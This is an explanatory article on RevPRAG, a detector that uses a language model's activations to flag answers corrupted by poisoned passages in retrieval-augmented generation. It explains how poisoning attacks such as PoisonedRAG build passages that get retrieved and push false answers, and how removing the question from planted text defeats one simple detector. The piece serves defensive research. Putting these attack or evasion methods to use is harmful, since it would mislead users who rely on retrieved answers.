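# RevPRAG: detecting poisoned answers in retrieval-augmented generation from a language model's activations

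## What is RAG poisoning, and what does RevPRAG try to detect?

Many AI question-answering systems look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG poisoning, someone adds false text to the document collection, which can change the answers users get. RevPRAG uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the question and the documents, to classify an answer as correct or as the product of planted text.

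Xue Tan, Hao Luan, Mingyu Luo, Xiaoyan Sun, Ping Chen and Jun Dai, of Fudan University and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, developed the method. They posted the first preprint in November 2024 as *Knowledge Database or Poison Base?* and renamed the paper *RevPRAG* in later versions. It was published in November 2025 in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on natural language processing. The final version of *RevPRAG* reports that the method can catch 98% of poisoned answers while wrongly flagging about 1% of correct ones.

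### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at a certain date and is limited on many specialist subjects, and the model may make up plausible answers when it lacks the facts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. A RAG system has three parts: a knowledge database of texts, a retriever that searches it, and the language model that writes the answer.

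Tan and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about the world's highest mountain. Before anyone asks anything, the system converts every text in the knowledge database into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. When the question arrives, the system converts it into a vector as well. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, set out the whole sequence formally, and the central step is a comparison. If f turns a question into a vector and g does the same for a text, the retriever computes for each text T and question Q

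score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

where "sim" is a measure of similarity. A common choice is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Texts about tall mountains score high against the mountain question, and texts about tax law score low.

The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring texts. Tan and colleagues use k = 5 in most of their tests. Software puts those five texts into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer briefly from the context, or to reply "I don't know" if the answer is not there. The model answers "Everest".

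No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. The score measures how closely a text resembles the question, and a passage claiming that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain scores about as high as an accurate one. The prompt then directs the model to rely on whatever the retriever returned.

### Planting false passages

RAG poisoning exploits that gap. The attacker adds texts to the knowledge database so that the model gives an answer the attacker has chosen, here "Fuji". The language model and the retriever are unchanged. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to add such texts. An attacker can edit Wikipedia pages, or post fake news or run a malicious website if the database draws on the open web. An insider can add a file to a company's private collection. The paper cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously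 edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Its examples of what an attacker might want include a false report that a company faces bankruptcy and a recommendation skewed towards one brand.

PoisonedRAG is also the name of Zou and colleagues' attack, which Tan and colleagues mainly use to test their detector. Every planted passage has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough to rank among the top k for the target question, since the model receives only those passages, and it must then lead the model to give the chosen answer. These conditions can conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question about the highest mountain would score extremely well but contain nothing about Fuji. Zou and colleagues therefore compose each passage from two parts, one that gets it retrieved and one that contains the false claim.

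They tested whether both conditions were necessary by trying attacks that lacked one. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with a database drawn from Wikipedia, planting only the question got the text retrieved every time but produced the attacker's answer for just 3% of questions. Planting the false claim without the part that aids retrieval succeeded for 69%, and the complete attack succeeded for 97%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the false claim alone succeeded every time, because a passage written to support a wrong answer is often already similar enough to the question to be retrieved. An attacker may therefore only need to write a relevant false passage, which takes no technical skill.

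The system gave the attacker's answer to 90% of the targeted questions (the attack success rate) when the attacker planted five texts per question in a database of millions. The rate was 97% on Natural Questions for a system running Google's PaLM 2 model over 2,681,468 clean texts, with an attacker who had no access to the retriever. Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each dataset, all with short factual answers. They counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's output, so a sentence rejecting that answer could also count. Checking by hand gave similar rates, with 98% instead of 97% for PaLM 2 and 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4.

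In later work, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) restrict the attacker to a single planted text per question and still report better results than existing attacks, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Working RAG systems cut long documents into chunks before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026), which presents another attack, argues that existing attacks are effective only when documents are short enough to escape this step. Academic tests often use databases of very short texts, where the problem does not arise, so success rates such as 97% may overstate how well the same passages would work inside longer documents.

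The threat also affects commercial products, at least under conditions favorable to the attacker. In *The RAG Paradox* (2025), researchers invented fictional people, put documents about them on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and confirmed that ChatGPT and Perplexity answered questions about them correctly. After the researchers uploaded poisoned documents, accuracy fell by 95% in ChatGPT and 65% in Perplexity. Fictional people are an easy target because the model has no information about them except the retrieved documents. A false claim about Everest would have to compete with many accurate search results and with what the model learned in training.

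Tan and colleagues also use two other methods to make poisoned passages. GARAG, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2024, slightly alters genuine documents while preserving the words of the correct answer. It repeatedly mutates the documents and selects among the variants to find the most damaging ones. PRCAP, which appears as PAPRAG in parts of the RevPRAG preprint, comes from Zhong, Huang and colleagues' *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023). It swaps individual words or word fragments in a passage until retrievers return that passage for a wide range of questions.

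PRCAP alone targets the retriever, not the answer. With fifty passages tuned on Natural Questions, it reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions in a collection of financial texts. When Zou and colleagues tested this kind of passage on complete RAG systems, the retriever almost always returned it, but the systems gave the attacker's chosen answer only 1% to 3% of the time. Zhong and colleagues showed that a passage can carry a fixed false message while the rest of its text is tuned for retrieval, though such passages are retrieved for fewer questions. Ten of them surfaced for 59.6% of questions, compared with 98.1% for ten passages without a fixed message. PRCAP seems to need an addition like this to produce the wrong answers that RevPRAG looks for.

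### The attacker RevPRAG assumes

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. In Tan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker picks a set of questions and a false answer for each, and can add a few texts per question to the knowledge database. The attacker knows the retriever, and so can tune a passage to get a high retrieval score, but knows nothing about the language model that will process it.

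It is reasonable to assume that the attacker can inspect the retriever, because many systems use one that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG program from NVIDIA that uses a public retriever by default. The assumption also makes little difference, since their attack on Natural Questions with PaLM 2 succeeded 97% of the time whether or not the attacker could inspect the retriever.

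The assumption that the attacker cannot examine the language model is more favorable to the defender. RevPRAG relies on the model's internal values, and such an attacker has no direct way to craft passages that keep those values looking normal. However, the models Tan and colleagues tested, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, can all be downloaded. An attacker who guessed which model a system was running could study a private copy, and the threat model does not cover this case.

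To use RevPRAG, a defender needs white-box access, which is the ability to read the model's internal values as well as its text output. An organization that runs a model on its own machines has this access, but a customer who receives only text from a commercial model over the internet would need the provider's help.

### What the detector looks at, and what it judges

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token. These vectors, called activations, are intermediate results in computing the next word of the answer. RevPRAG takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has processed the question and all five passages. A small neural network then compares these activations with labelled examples.

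The method depends on those activations differing between correct and poisoned answers, and Tan and colleagues report that they do. Their explanation is that clean passages agree with what the model learned in training, whereas poisoned ones conflict with it, and the conflict affects the activations. This fits the mountain example well, since the fact about Everest appears many times in any large model's training data and a passage about Fuji contradicts it. It fits less well when the model has no prior knowledge to contradict, which is also when people have most reason to use RAG. Examples are the invented people in *The RAG Paradox* and a company's internal records.

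Tan and colleagues judge the response rather than the retrieved texts because, they say, its correctness is a more robust indication of poisoning than the input. Attackers can write false passages in many ways, and a filter built to detect one method may miss another. Tan and colleagues argue that if every successful attack ends with the model giving a false answer because of the retrieved texts, a detector for that outcome should work however the attacker produced them.

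The choice also determines what counts as an attack. Arzanipour and colleagues consider poisoning successful once the system retrieves at least one planted document. By that definition, the attack succeeds if the system retrieves the Fuji passage, even if the model ignores it and answers "Everest". RevPRAG should not flag this case, because the response is not poisoned. This spares users warnings about poison that did no harm, but the passage stays in the database and may mislead the model when a question is worded differently. When RevPRAG does flag an answer, it does not identify which of the five passages is false, so someone still has to find it.

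Two rates measure a detector's performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned cases that it flags. If 100 users receive the answer "Fuji" because of planted passages and the detector flags 98 of those answers, the TPR is 98%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake. If it flags one of 100 correct answers of "Everest", the FPR is 1%. Both rates are needed because a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect TPR. Tan and colleagues compute the FPR on correct answers. Wrong answers that the model makes up despite clean passages count toward neither rate, and they test separately whether RevPRAG can tell these errors from poisoning.

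The headline figures of 98% and 1% are also not enough to work out how often an alarm would be right, because that depends on how common poisoning is. Suppose one answer in every thousand is poisoned. Out of 100,000 answers, the detector would catch 98 of the 100 poisoned ones, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,900. That is 999 false alarms, or about ten for every correct one.

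## How does RevPRAG turn activations into a verdict?

RevPRAG records the activations that the language model computes for a question and its passages, then uses a neural network to condense them into a short vector. It gives the answer the label of the most similar labelled example. Much of this design comes from *LLM Factoscope* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which presents a detector for false answers that a language model gives without retrieved documents.

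### Building the labelled examples

The network needs examples of both correct and poisoned answers, so Tan and colleagues attack their own test systems, mainly with PoisonedRAG. They use questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a Microsoft collection based on questions people typed into Bing. For each of the three sets, they assemble 3,000 examples, half clean and half poisoned. Each example consists of a question, its accompanying text and an answer.

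RevPRAG uses 70% of the examples (2,100) to train its network and 20% (600) to test it. The remaining 10% (300) form the support set, the labelled collection with which RevPRAG compares each new case. In earlier work, He and colleagues trained their detector for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, on far more examples (57,614).

### Reading the activations

RevPRAG runs each prompt through the language model and saves the last token's activations at every layer. In the models that Tan and colleagues use, a token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. The saved activations form a grid with one row per layer. For Llama 2 7B, He and colleagues record 11,008 values at each of 32 layers, or about 350,000 numbers for a single question.

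At this point the model has not produced any of its answer, so the activations RevPRAG uses to judge that answer depend only on the prompt. Many systems pick each word of an answer at random, weighted by probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mixture of true and false passages gives the model a 60% chance of answering "Fuji" and a 40% chance of answering "Everest". Two users could send the same prompt and get different answers. The activations at the end of the prompt would be the same for both, so RevPRAG would give both answers the same label, and one of those labels would be wrong.

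The gap is wider for long answers, where the model determines much of the content after the reading. He and colleagues can repeat their reading at each new position in the answer. With an early reading, though, a system could run the check and withhold an answer before writing any of it.

RevPRAG next puts the activations on a common scale:

Act_norm = (Act − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the activations in the dataset and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. For example, if the mean were 5 and the standard deviation were 2, an activation of 9 would become 2, because it lies two standard deviations above the mean.

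### Training the network

The rescaled grid goes into ResNet18, an 18-layer neural network designed to recognize images. Its small filters combine neighbouring pixels in a picture to pick out edges and then larger shapes. Here they combine activations from neighbouring layers and from neighbouring positions within a layer, and He and colleagues chose ResNet18 to capture both kinds of relationship. The analogy with images is imperfect, because adjacent pixels usually belong to the same object, while the order of the numbers within a layer is arbitrary. The choice of network may not matter much for activations, since the performance of He and colleagues' detector declined only slightly when they replaced the ResNet18 that processes activations with a simpler network.

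ResNet18 turns each grid into an embedding, a much shorter vector. Training adjusts the network so that examples of the same class have embeddings close together and examples of different classes have embeddings far apart. Face-recognition systems use the same technique to place two photographs of one person near each other. Each training step works on a triplet of examples. The anchor can be any example, the positive is another example of the same class, and the negative comes from the other class. The triplet loss measures how far the network is from the desired arrangement:

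L = max(Dist(a, p) − Dist(a, n) + margin, 0)

Dist(a, p) is the distance from the anchor to the positive, and Dist(a, n) is the distance from the anchor to the negative. The margin is how much larger Dist(a, n) should be than Dist(a, p).

In an invented example with a margin of 1, a poisoned anchor lies 0.6 from another poisoned example and 1.0 from a clean one, so the loss is 0.6 − 1.0 + 1 = 0.6. The anchor is closer to its own class by only 0.4, which is less than the margin, so training changes the network to widen the difference. If the distances were 0.2 and 1.5, the sum would be 0.2 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.3. The formula replaces a negative sum with 0, so this triplet would cause no further change.

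"Positive" means "poisoned" in the true positive rate (TPR), but in the triplet loss it means "same class as the anchor", so the positive for a clean anchor is another clean example.

Tan and colleagues do not state their margin, although it affects which triplets the network learns from. With a margin of 0.3, the first triplet above would give 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.1, so its loss would be 0 and the network would not learn from it. LLM Factoscope uses a margin of 1.0. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.3 in a related detector for task drift, which occurs when a document contains hidden instructions and the model departs from what the user asked. Tan and colleagues also do not state the embedding's length, which is 64 numbers in LLM Factoscope and 1,024 in the task-drift detector.

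Anyone rebuilding RevPRAG would also have to decide which triplets to use. Abdelnabi and colleagues first assembled theirs in advance, pairing each clean example with its own poisoned counterpart. The loss quickly became very low, but the network still did poorly on new cases. It did much better once they searched each batch for negatives that the network still placed too close to the anchor.

### Labelling a new answer

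To judge a new answer, RevPRAG computes an embedding from the activations behind it, measures the distance to each support example's embedding, and copies the label of the nearest example. Suppose the support set has only three examples, and the embedding for the answer "Fuji" is 0.85 and 0.42 away from two clean examples and 0.14 away from a poisoned one. RevPRAG then labels the answer poisoned. The poisoned example could come from a question about a film director rather than a mountain, provided that the network has learned to place poisoned cases together whatever their subject.

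Because only the nearest support example counts, one mislabelled or unusual example can decide a case. The method also has no threshold to adjust. Abdelnabi and colleagues' triplet network flags a case when a distance exceeds a chosen limit, and an operator could raise that limit to reduce false alarms, though it would then miss more attacks. An adjustable threshold would be useful where poisoning is rare and most alarms are false. An operator could add one to RevPRAG by comparing the distances to the nearest clean and nearest poisoned examples, but the published method outputs only a label.

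Tan and colleagues prefer a support set to an ordinary classifier because it is easier to update. If users start asking a new kind of question, the operator can add a few labelled examples without retraining the network. The set need not be large. They tried sizes from 50 to 250 on Llama 2 7B and found that size had no significant effect on detection.

The benefit of a triplet network may be flexibility more than accuracy. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared theirs with a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With well-chosen layers, the linear classifier reached at least 0.99 on all six language models, and the triplet network reached at least 0.98.

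### Why poisoned answers might look different

This pipeline works only if the activations of poisoned answers have something in common. Tan and colleagues justified this assumption in the first preprint by arguing that poisoned text conflicts with what the model learned in training. In the final version, they argue only that different responses should produce different activations.

The later argument is safer but explains less. The activations at the end of the prompt determine the probabilities for the first word of the answer, so "Everest" and "Fuji" will usually come with different activations, but so will two correct answers, such as "Everest" and "Paris". A detector needs a difference that poisoned answers share across many subjects and that correct answers lack. A conflict between the poisoned answer and what the model learned in training could produce such a difference. Without that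 conflict, the only evidence for the difference is what Tan and colleagues observed.

RevPRAG's visual evidence comes from t-SNE, a method that plots complex data in two dimensions so that similar items tend to appear close together. Correct and poisoned responses form distinct groups in these plots. In another pair of plots, for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, poisoned responses are separate from errors that the model made up, which suggests that the signal doesn't just mark wrong answers in general. The plots cannot show what causes the separation. PoisonedRAG includes text in each passage only to get the passage retrieved, and several such passages in one prompt might alter the activations whether or not their claims conflict with information stored in the model.

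Earlier research gave some reason to expect a useful signal in the activations. A study by He and colleagues found that certain neurons in GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, were more active when it gave true answers. They also warned that activations depend on the subject, since a question about art may activate different neurons from a question about science. Their full detector, which was over 96% accurate, has the advantage of also using three measures that depend less on the subject. These track how the model's candidate words and their probabilities change from layer to layer. RevPRAG uses only the activations.

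The task-drift detector is closer to RevPRAG's setting because it examines a model that is processing outside documents. It also reads activations at the last token of the prompt, but it does so twice, once with the user's request alone and once with the document added, and looks for a change. RevPRAG takes a single reading, without a baseline. Abdelnabi and colleagues found the signal about equally strong whether or not the model had obeyed the hidden instruction, which suits their purpose of detecting the instruction itself. If the same were true of RevPRAG's signal, RevPRAG would flag the answer whenever the Fuji passage was in the prompt, even when the model ignored the passage and answered "Everest".

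*Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2025) addresses misleading or unhelpful information rather than hidden instructions. It uses classifiers based on a model's internal representations to filter retrieved knowledge, and reports substantial improvements in RAG performance, even with noisy databases. This also makes it more plausible that activations carry information about the quality of retrieved text, though filtering unhelpful passages is a different task from detecting successful attacks.

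### Cost and requirements

RevPRAG adds very little delay. The language model computes the activations anyway when it answers, so saving them does not require a second run. On Llama 3 8B, Tan and colleagues report that RevPRAG takes about 0.002 seconds per case, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 seconds for LLM Factoscope. A training epoch (one pass through the data) takes 19 to 24 seconds, compared with 92 to 101. LLM Factoscope is slower because it runs four networks, one for each of its measures, while RevPRAG runs one. If RevPRAG needed the 30 epochs that He and colleagues use, training would take roughly 10 to 12 minutes.

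Collecting the training activations should also be quick. Abdelnabi and colleagues needed 36 to 96 hours per model for a dataset with more than 800,000 training examples, and at that rate 3,000 examples would take less than half an hour. Obtaining suitable examples is harder, because a defender has to plant false passages in a test copy of the system and record cases in which the model gives the false answer.

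The defender needs white-box access both to collect those examples and to check each live answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that companies offering language models as a service could run the detector themselves.

The labelled activations must also come from the model that the detector will protect. Grid sizes differ between models, and He and colleagues record 6,400 values per layer for GPT2-XL but 13,824 for Llama 2 13B. Even when two grids are the same size, the same position can have a different meaning in each. He and colleagues trained separate detectors for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, although Vicuna is a further-trained version of Llama 2 with a grid of the same size. An organization that switches language models would therefore have to repeat the attacks, collect new activations and retrain the detector.

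## How well did it work in its authors' tests, and what do those tests measure?

Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on every combination of five language models and three question sets, planting five passages for each targeted question. RevPRAG caught between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned responses and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7.0% of correct ones. Each cell in the table below gives the true positive rate (TPR) followed by the false positive rate (FPR), in percent.

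| Language model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 98.2 / 0.6 | 97.2 / 1.6 | 98.8 / 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.4 / 0.6 | 98.5 / 6.1 | 98.9 / 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.5 / 1.9 | 97.7 / 2.2 | 99.9 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6 / 0.9 | 97.3 / 1.7 | 97.8 / 1.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.9 / 1.9 | 97.0 / 7.0 | 99.3 / 2.5 |

The abstract's TPR of 98% matches the average of these results. Its FPR of "close to 1%" is slightly low, because the 15 rates average about 2%. Most of the difference comes from HotpotQA, where the average is 3.7%, compared with about 1% on each of the other two sets.

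These percentages are based on fairly few cases. Each question set has 600 test examples, about 300 of them clean, so an FPR of 1% means three false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so small differences between models mean little. The 7.0% for Llama 2 13B, or about 21 false alarms, is too high for chance to explain. The lowest figure, 0.1%, is less than one false alarm in 300, so it must come from a larger test set or an average over several runs.

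### Changing the system and the attack

Tan and colleagues also varied one part of the setup at a time, using HotpotQA and three of the models (GPT2-XL, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B). The TPR stayed between 96.6% and 99.9% across four retrievers, and between 96.1% and 98.6% across the three attacks (PoisonedRAG, GARAG and PRCAP).

The FPR was less steady. For Llama 2 7B it was 6.1% with the Contriever retriever but 1.8% with a version further trained on MS-MARCO. The same change raised the FPR for GPT2-XL from 1.6% to 5.7%. In another test, Tan and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The TPR changed by less than one percentage point, but the FPR fell from 6.1% to 1.1% for Llama 2 7B and rose from 1.7% to 4.3% for Llama 3 8B, so their description of the effect as minimal is accurate only for the TPR.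 No model or retriever was consistently better, so an operator could not predict a particular system's FPR from these results and would have to measure it.

When the prompt contained only one planted passage alongside four clean ones, RevPRAG still caught 97.0% to 98.9% of the poisoned responses, with a false positive rate of 2.2% to 4.9%. Tan and colleagues argue that the model bases its answer on planted passages, even when they are outnumbered, because they resemble the question more closely than clean ones do.

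Most questions in the three sets have short factual answers. To test longer answers, Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select 3,000 open-ended questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, such as how to make a relationship last. Long answers rarely match the attacker's word for word, so they counted an attack as successful when the model's answer was similar enough to the attacker's. RevPRAG had a TPR of 98.2% to 99.5% and an FPR of 0.1% to 3.3% on these questions, at least as good as its results on factual ones. This is a little surprising, because RevPRAG uses activations from before the model starts its answer.

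The final version of the paper adds a test in which Tan and colleagues inserted typing errors into clean texts only. The test measures whether such errors cause false alarms, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could avoid detection by adding them to the planted passages.

### Comparison with five other methods

Tan and colleagues compared RevPRAG with five other methods on Llama 3 8B. Two of them, Chain-of-Scrutiny and MDP, come from research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model produce an output chosen by an attacker.

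Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model write out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning fits the answer. It did badly. On HotpotQA it flagged 19.4% of poisoned cases and 25.0% of clean ones, so a flagged answer was less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one. Tan and colleagues point out that the method looks for a shortcut from a trigger to an output. RAG poisoning involves no such shortcut, since a model can reason logically from a false passage to a false answer.

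MDP hides parts of the input and measures how sensitive the model is to the change. It caught 88.6% to 98.6% of poisoned cases, and on MS-MARCO it caught slightly more than RevPRAG (98.6% against 97.8%). But it raised far more false alarms than RevPRAG, at rates of 10.8% on Natural Questions, 18.1% on MS-MARCO and 37.2% on HotpotQA.

Beating two methods designed for a different attack is weak evidence for using activations. A more demanding comparison is with a text classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, which judges the retrieved text and does not use the answering model's activations at all. It came close to RevPRAG:

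| Method | Natural Questions, TPR / FPR | HotpotQA, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | 98.6 / 0.9 | 97.3 / 1.7 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 97.7 / 6.3 | 95.6 / 1.8 |

RevPRAG has a clear advantage on Natural Questions, where the classifier raised about seven times as many false alarms as RevPRAG did. On HotpotQA, the two differ by less than two percentage points in true positive rate and barely at all in false positive rate. Such a classifier also works without white-box access, so an organization that uses a commercial model could run one itself and may find a modest loss of accuracy acceptable.

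### Questions from an unfamiliar source

The results so far come from detectors trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. The first and third preprint versions also report results for detectors trained on two datasets and tested on the remaining one. These results are closer to what an operator would face, since users also ask kinds of questions that are not in the training data, but the fifth version omits them.

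RevPRAG still performed fairly well on unfamiliar questions from two of the datasets. On Natural Questions, the TPR was at least 98.0% for all four models tested, and the FPR was 0.7% to 7.8%. On HotpotQA, the TPR was 94.2% to 97.8% and the FPR was 2.5% to 8.9%. MS-MARCO was much harder, with a TPR of 88.1% to 95.6% and an FPR of 6.6% to 14.9%. For Llama 2 7B, the detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of correct answers when it was trained on MS-MARCO and 14.9% when it was not.

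Tan and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions has simpler questions than the other two sets, and that a detector trained on complex tasks works well on simple ones but not the reverse. This doesn't explain why MS-MARCO was so much harder than HotpotQA, which they also class as complex. RevPRAG did very well on MS-MARCO when its training included that set, so the problem seems to be a mismatch between training and test data. MS-MARCO's search queries and the texts that go with them may differ from those in the other sets in ways that affect the detector. Training on all three sets restored the TPR to at least 98.5% and kept the FPR at or below 3.5%, so wider training data helps when an operator can anticipate the kinds of question that will arrive. Results from outside the team are lower still. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measured an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.75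 for RevPRAG on their own test cases.

### How often an alarm would be right

Half of the examples in Tan and colleagues' data are poisoned, whereas poisoning in a working system would presumably be rare. If p is the share of answers that are poisoned, the share of alarms that are correct is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

When poisoning is rare, the FPR matters far more than the TPR because nearly all the answers the detector examines are clean. The next table applies the formula to the headline rates, the worst FPR in the main results, and the worst FPR on unfamiliar questions.

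| Detector performance | Half poisoned | 1 in 100 poisoned | 1 in 1,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline (98% TPR, 1% FPR) | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA (97.0%, 7.0%) | 93% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 7B on unfamiliar MS-MARCO (88.6%, 14.9%) | 86% | 6% | 0.6% |

If 1.4% of alarms were for poisoned answers, a reviewer would check about 70 correct answers for each poisoned one. The best result in the main table is a true positive rate of 99.9% with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even at those rates, only half of the alarms would be correct if one answer in 1,000 were poisoned. RevPRAG would be more useful as a first filter, followed by a slower check of the answers it flags, than for blocking answers automatically.

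### A false answer or a planted passage?

Tan and colleagues present RevPRAG as a method for classifying responses, but their main test cannot show that it works this way. For each set of questions, they use 1,500 examples with clean passages and correct answers, and 1,500 with poisoned passages and the attacker's answers. Because the passages and the answer always change together, a detector that responded only to planted text would get the same score as one that could distinguish correct answers from the attacker's.

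There are four possible combinations of passages and answer, and the tests cover three of them:

| | Correct answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | Main test | Hallucination test |
| Poisoned passages | Not covered | Main test |

Tan and colleagues trained RevPRAG to distinguish poisoned responses from hallucinations, which are false answers that the model makes up without an attacker's help. It identified 97.3% to 99.9% of the poisoned responses and mislabelled 0.1% to 6.9% of the hallucinations. Because both groups consist of false answers, this is good evidence that RevPRAG does more than detect errors. But only the poisoned responses had planted text in their prompts, so the result is equally consistent with RevPRAG detecting that text. This version was also trained with hallucinations in place of correct answers, so the test does not show how the main detector, which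 learned only from correct and poisoned responses, would label a hallucination.

RevPRAG may rely on the text of the retrieved passages. RoBERTa's success shows that the passages alone contain nearly enough information to separate the two classes in these data. The language model processes the same passages, so its activations could easily carry that information, and nothing in RevPRAG's training discourages the network from using it.

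Results from individual layers support the same conclusion, at least on Natural Questions. These results also appear in the first and third versions of the preprint but not the fifth. Using only activations from layer 0, the first of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, RevPRAG had a TPR of 99.6% and an FPR of 2.7% on that dataset. At that point, the activations reflect little beyond which words are in the prompt. The model has done almost none of the computation needed to compare a claim about Mount Fuji with what it learned in training, or to arrive at an answer. On HotpotQA, using only layers 0 to 5 gave a TPR above 97% and an FPR below 7% for every model.

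Other single-layer results complicate this reading. On HotpotQA, layer 0 of GPT2-XL did poorly, with a TPR of 71.3% and an FPR of 40.9%, while layer 15 reached 99.4% and 1.2%. Deeper processing therefore seems to help on questions that combine several facts. But layer 29 managed only 52.0% and 44.5%, little better than guessing, even though layers 22 and 47 both had a TPR of about 99%. It would be odd for the model to lose the relevant information and then recover it, so a failure in training the detector on layer 29 is a more likely cause. The same could be true of layer 0. Tan and colleagues conclude that using all the layers protects against such weak ones.

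Tests of other detectors show that planted passages can be detected from how they are constructed. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined PoisonedRAG's released code and found that it places the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. They built a trivial detector that mainly checks whether a passage contains the question. On PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions, it caught every planted passage and flagged 2.5% of clean ones, without any information about whether their contents were true. After they deleted the question from the planted passages, the same detector missed 88% of them, although the retriever still returned 93%. The AUC of RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt, fell from 0.953 to 0.758.

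Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations but did not run RevPRAG. They list its planted passages as undetermined because they found no released code, and they record no test in which Tan and colleagues removed the question. The threat model adds to the uncertainty, because an attacker who can inspect the retriever would use the version of PoisonedRAG that starts with the question and alters its words to raise the retrieval score. These passages might not contain the exact question, but the altered wording could be just as recognizable.

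The results on open-ended questions fit the same pattern. RevPRAG judged long answers as well as short ones from activations read at the end of the prompt, which would be expected if it depended on planted text. Long answers should have been harder to judge if it depended on the model having settled on a false answer.

These results make it plausible that much of RevPRAG's accuracy comes from detecting signs that text was planted. Tan and colleagues do not draw this inference from their published numbers, and the results do not rule out a real signal from the answer as well. Testing the combination missing from the table above, where the model answers "Everest" despite the Fuji passage, would help settle the question, because only a detector of planted text should flag it. Another test would be to write passages in PoisonedRAG's format that contain the correct answer and see whether RevPRAG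 flags them.

It would also be informative to train RevPRAG on one attack and test it on another, but Tan and colleagues report no such test. PoisonedRAG's newly written passages and GARAG's altered documents probably have different distinguishing features. RevPRAG's high scores on both could mean that it detects false answers, which both attacks produce, or that it learned each attack's features separately. A detector trained only on PoisonedRAG would have seen no examples of GARAG's alterations, so its TPR on GARAG would show how much it relied on features specific to PoisonedRAG.

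## How does it compare with other defenses, and do its results hold up elsewhere?

RevPRAG did much worse in an outside test than in the original paper's tests. Ren and colleagues ran the outside test to compare RevPRAG with D-SCAN, a rival detector they introduced in an August 2026 paper. They used HotpotQA, 2Wiki and Musique, three question sets that require combining facts from several documents. The clean version of each case had five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. For the poisoned version, they replaced two of those passages with PoisonedRAG texts.

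The table gives each method's AUC. ReDeEP and HaloScope are hallucination detectors. Qwen2.5 7B is a small general-purpose model not trained for the task.

| Method | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| ReDeEP | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| HaloScope | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Asking Qwen2.5 7B to spot poisoning worked better than RevPRAG on all three datasets. But this approach is not dependable, since a Qwen2.5 model with twice as many parameters scored only 0.63 to 0.73.

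### What D-SCAN measures

As a language model writes an answer, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next one. D-SCAN adds up the weights on each passage and divides by the passage's length, so that long passages do not score higher merely for being long. It then converts the results into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

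H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

Here wₖ is the share of attention that passage k receives. The entropy H is highest when all passages get equal shares and falls as attention concentrates on a few. With five equal shares of 0.2, H is 1.61. If two planted passages received 0.4 each and three clean ones split the remaining 0.2 equally, H would be 1.27.

Ren and colleagues found that entropy was lower in poisoned cases because the model concentrated on the planted passages. D-SCAN feeds this measure and several related ones, some computed over individual tokens, into a linear classifier. The paper credits the passage-level measures with most of the success, but the token-level measures mattered more on HotpotQA, where the AUC fell to 0.75 without them and to 0.80 without the passage-level ones.

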